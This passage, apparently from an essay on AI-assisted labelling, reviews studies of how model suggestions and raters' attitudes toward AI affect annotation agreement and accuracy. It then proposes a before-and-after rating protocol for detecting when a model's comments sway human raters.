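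*An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García et al., 2025) reports a more reassuring result. Eighteen volunteers divided videos into normal and abnormal events. Seeing a model's suggestions raised their agreement with one another from 0.62 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement, and hardly changed their agreement with the consensus. The researchers conclude that the suggestions removed noise without distorting anyone's judgment. But half of the people whose labels made up the consensus had seen the suggestions, so the consensus may have moved toward the model's labels.

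Raters' attitudes toward AI matter too. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), raters who liked AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Raters who disliked it were more accurate overall, though they sometimes changed correct labels.

None of these studies tested raters with relevant lived experience, who might resist a bad suggestion more firmly. If they don't, a model's comment that the phone-plan answer is harmless could lead the one rater who would have flagged it to let it pass. A correct warning about retaliation could instead persuade the other four to flag it. In both cases the raters would agree more, so a developer couldn't tell from their agreement which had happened. To find out, the developer could have raters judge each answer before seeing the model's comment, let them revise afterward, and record both ratings and the reason for any change.
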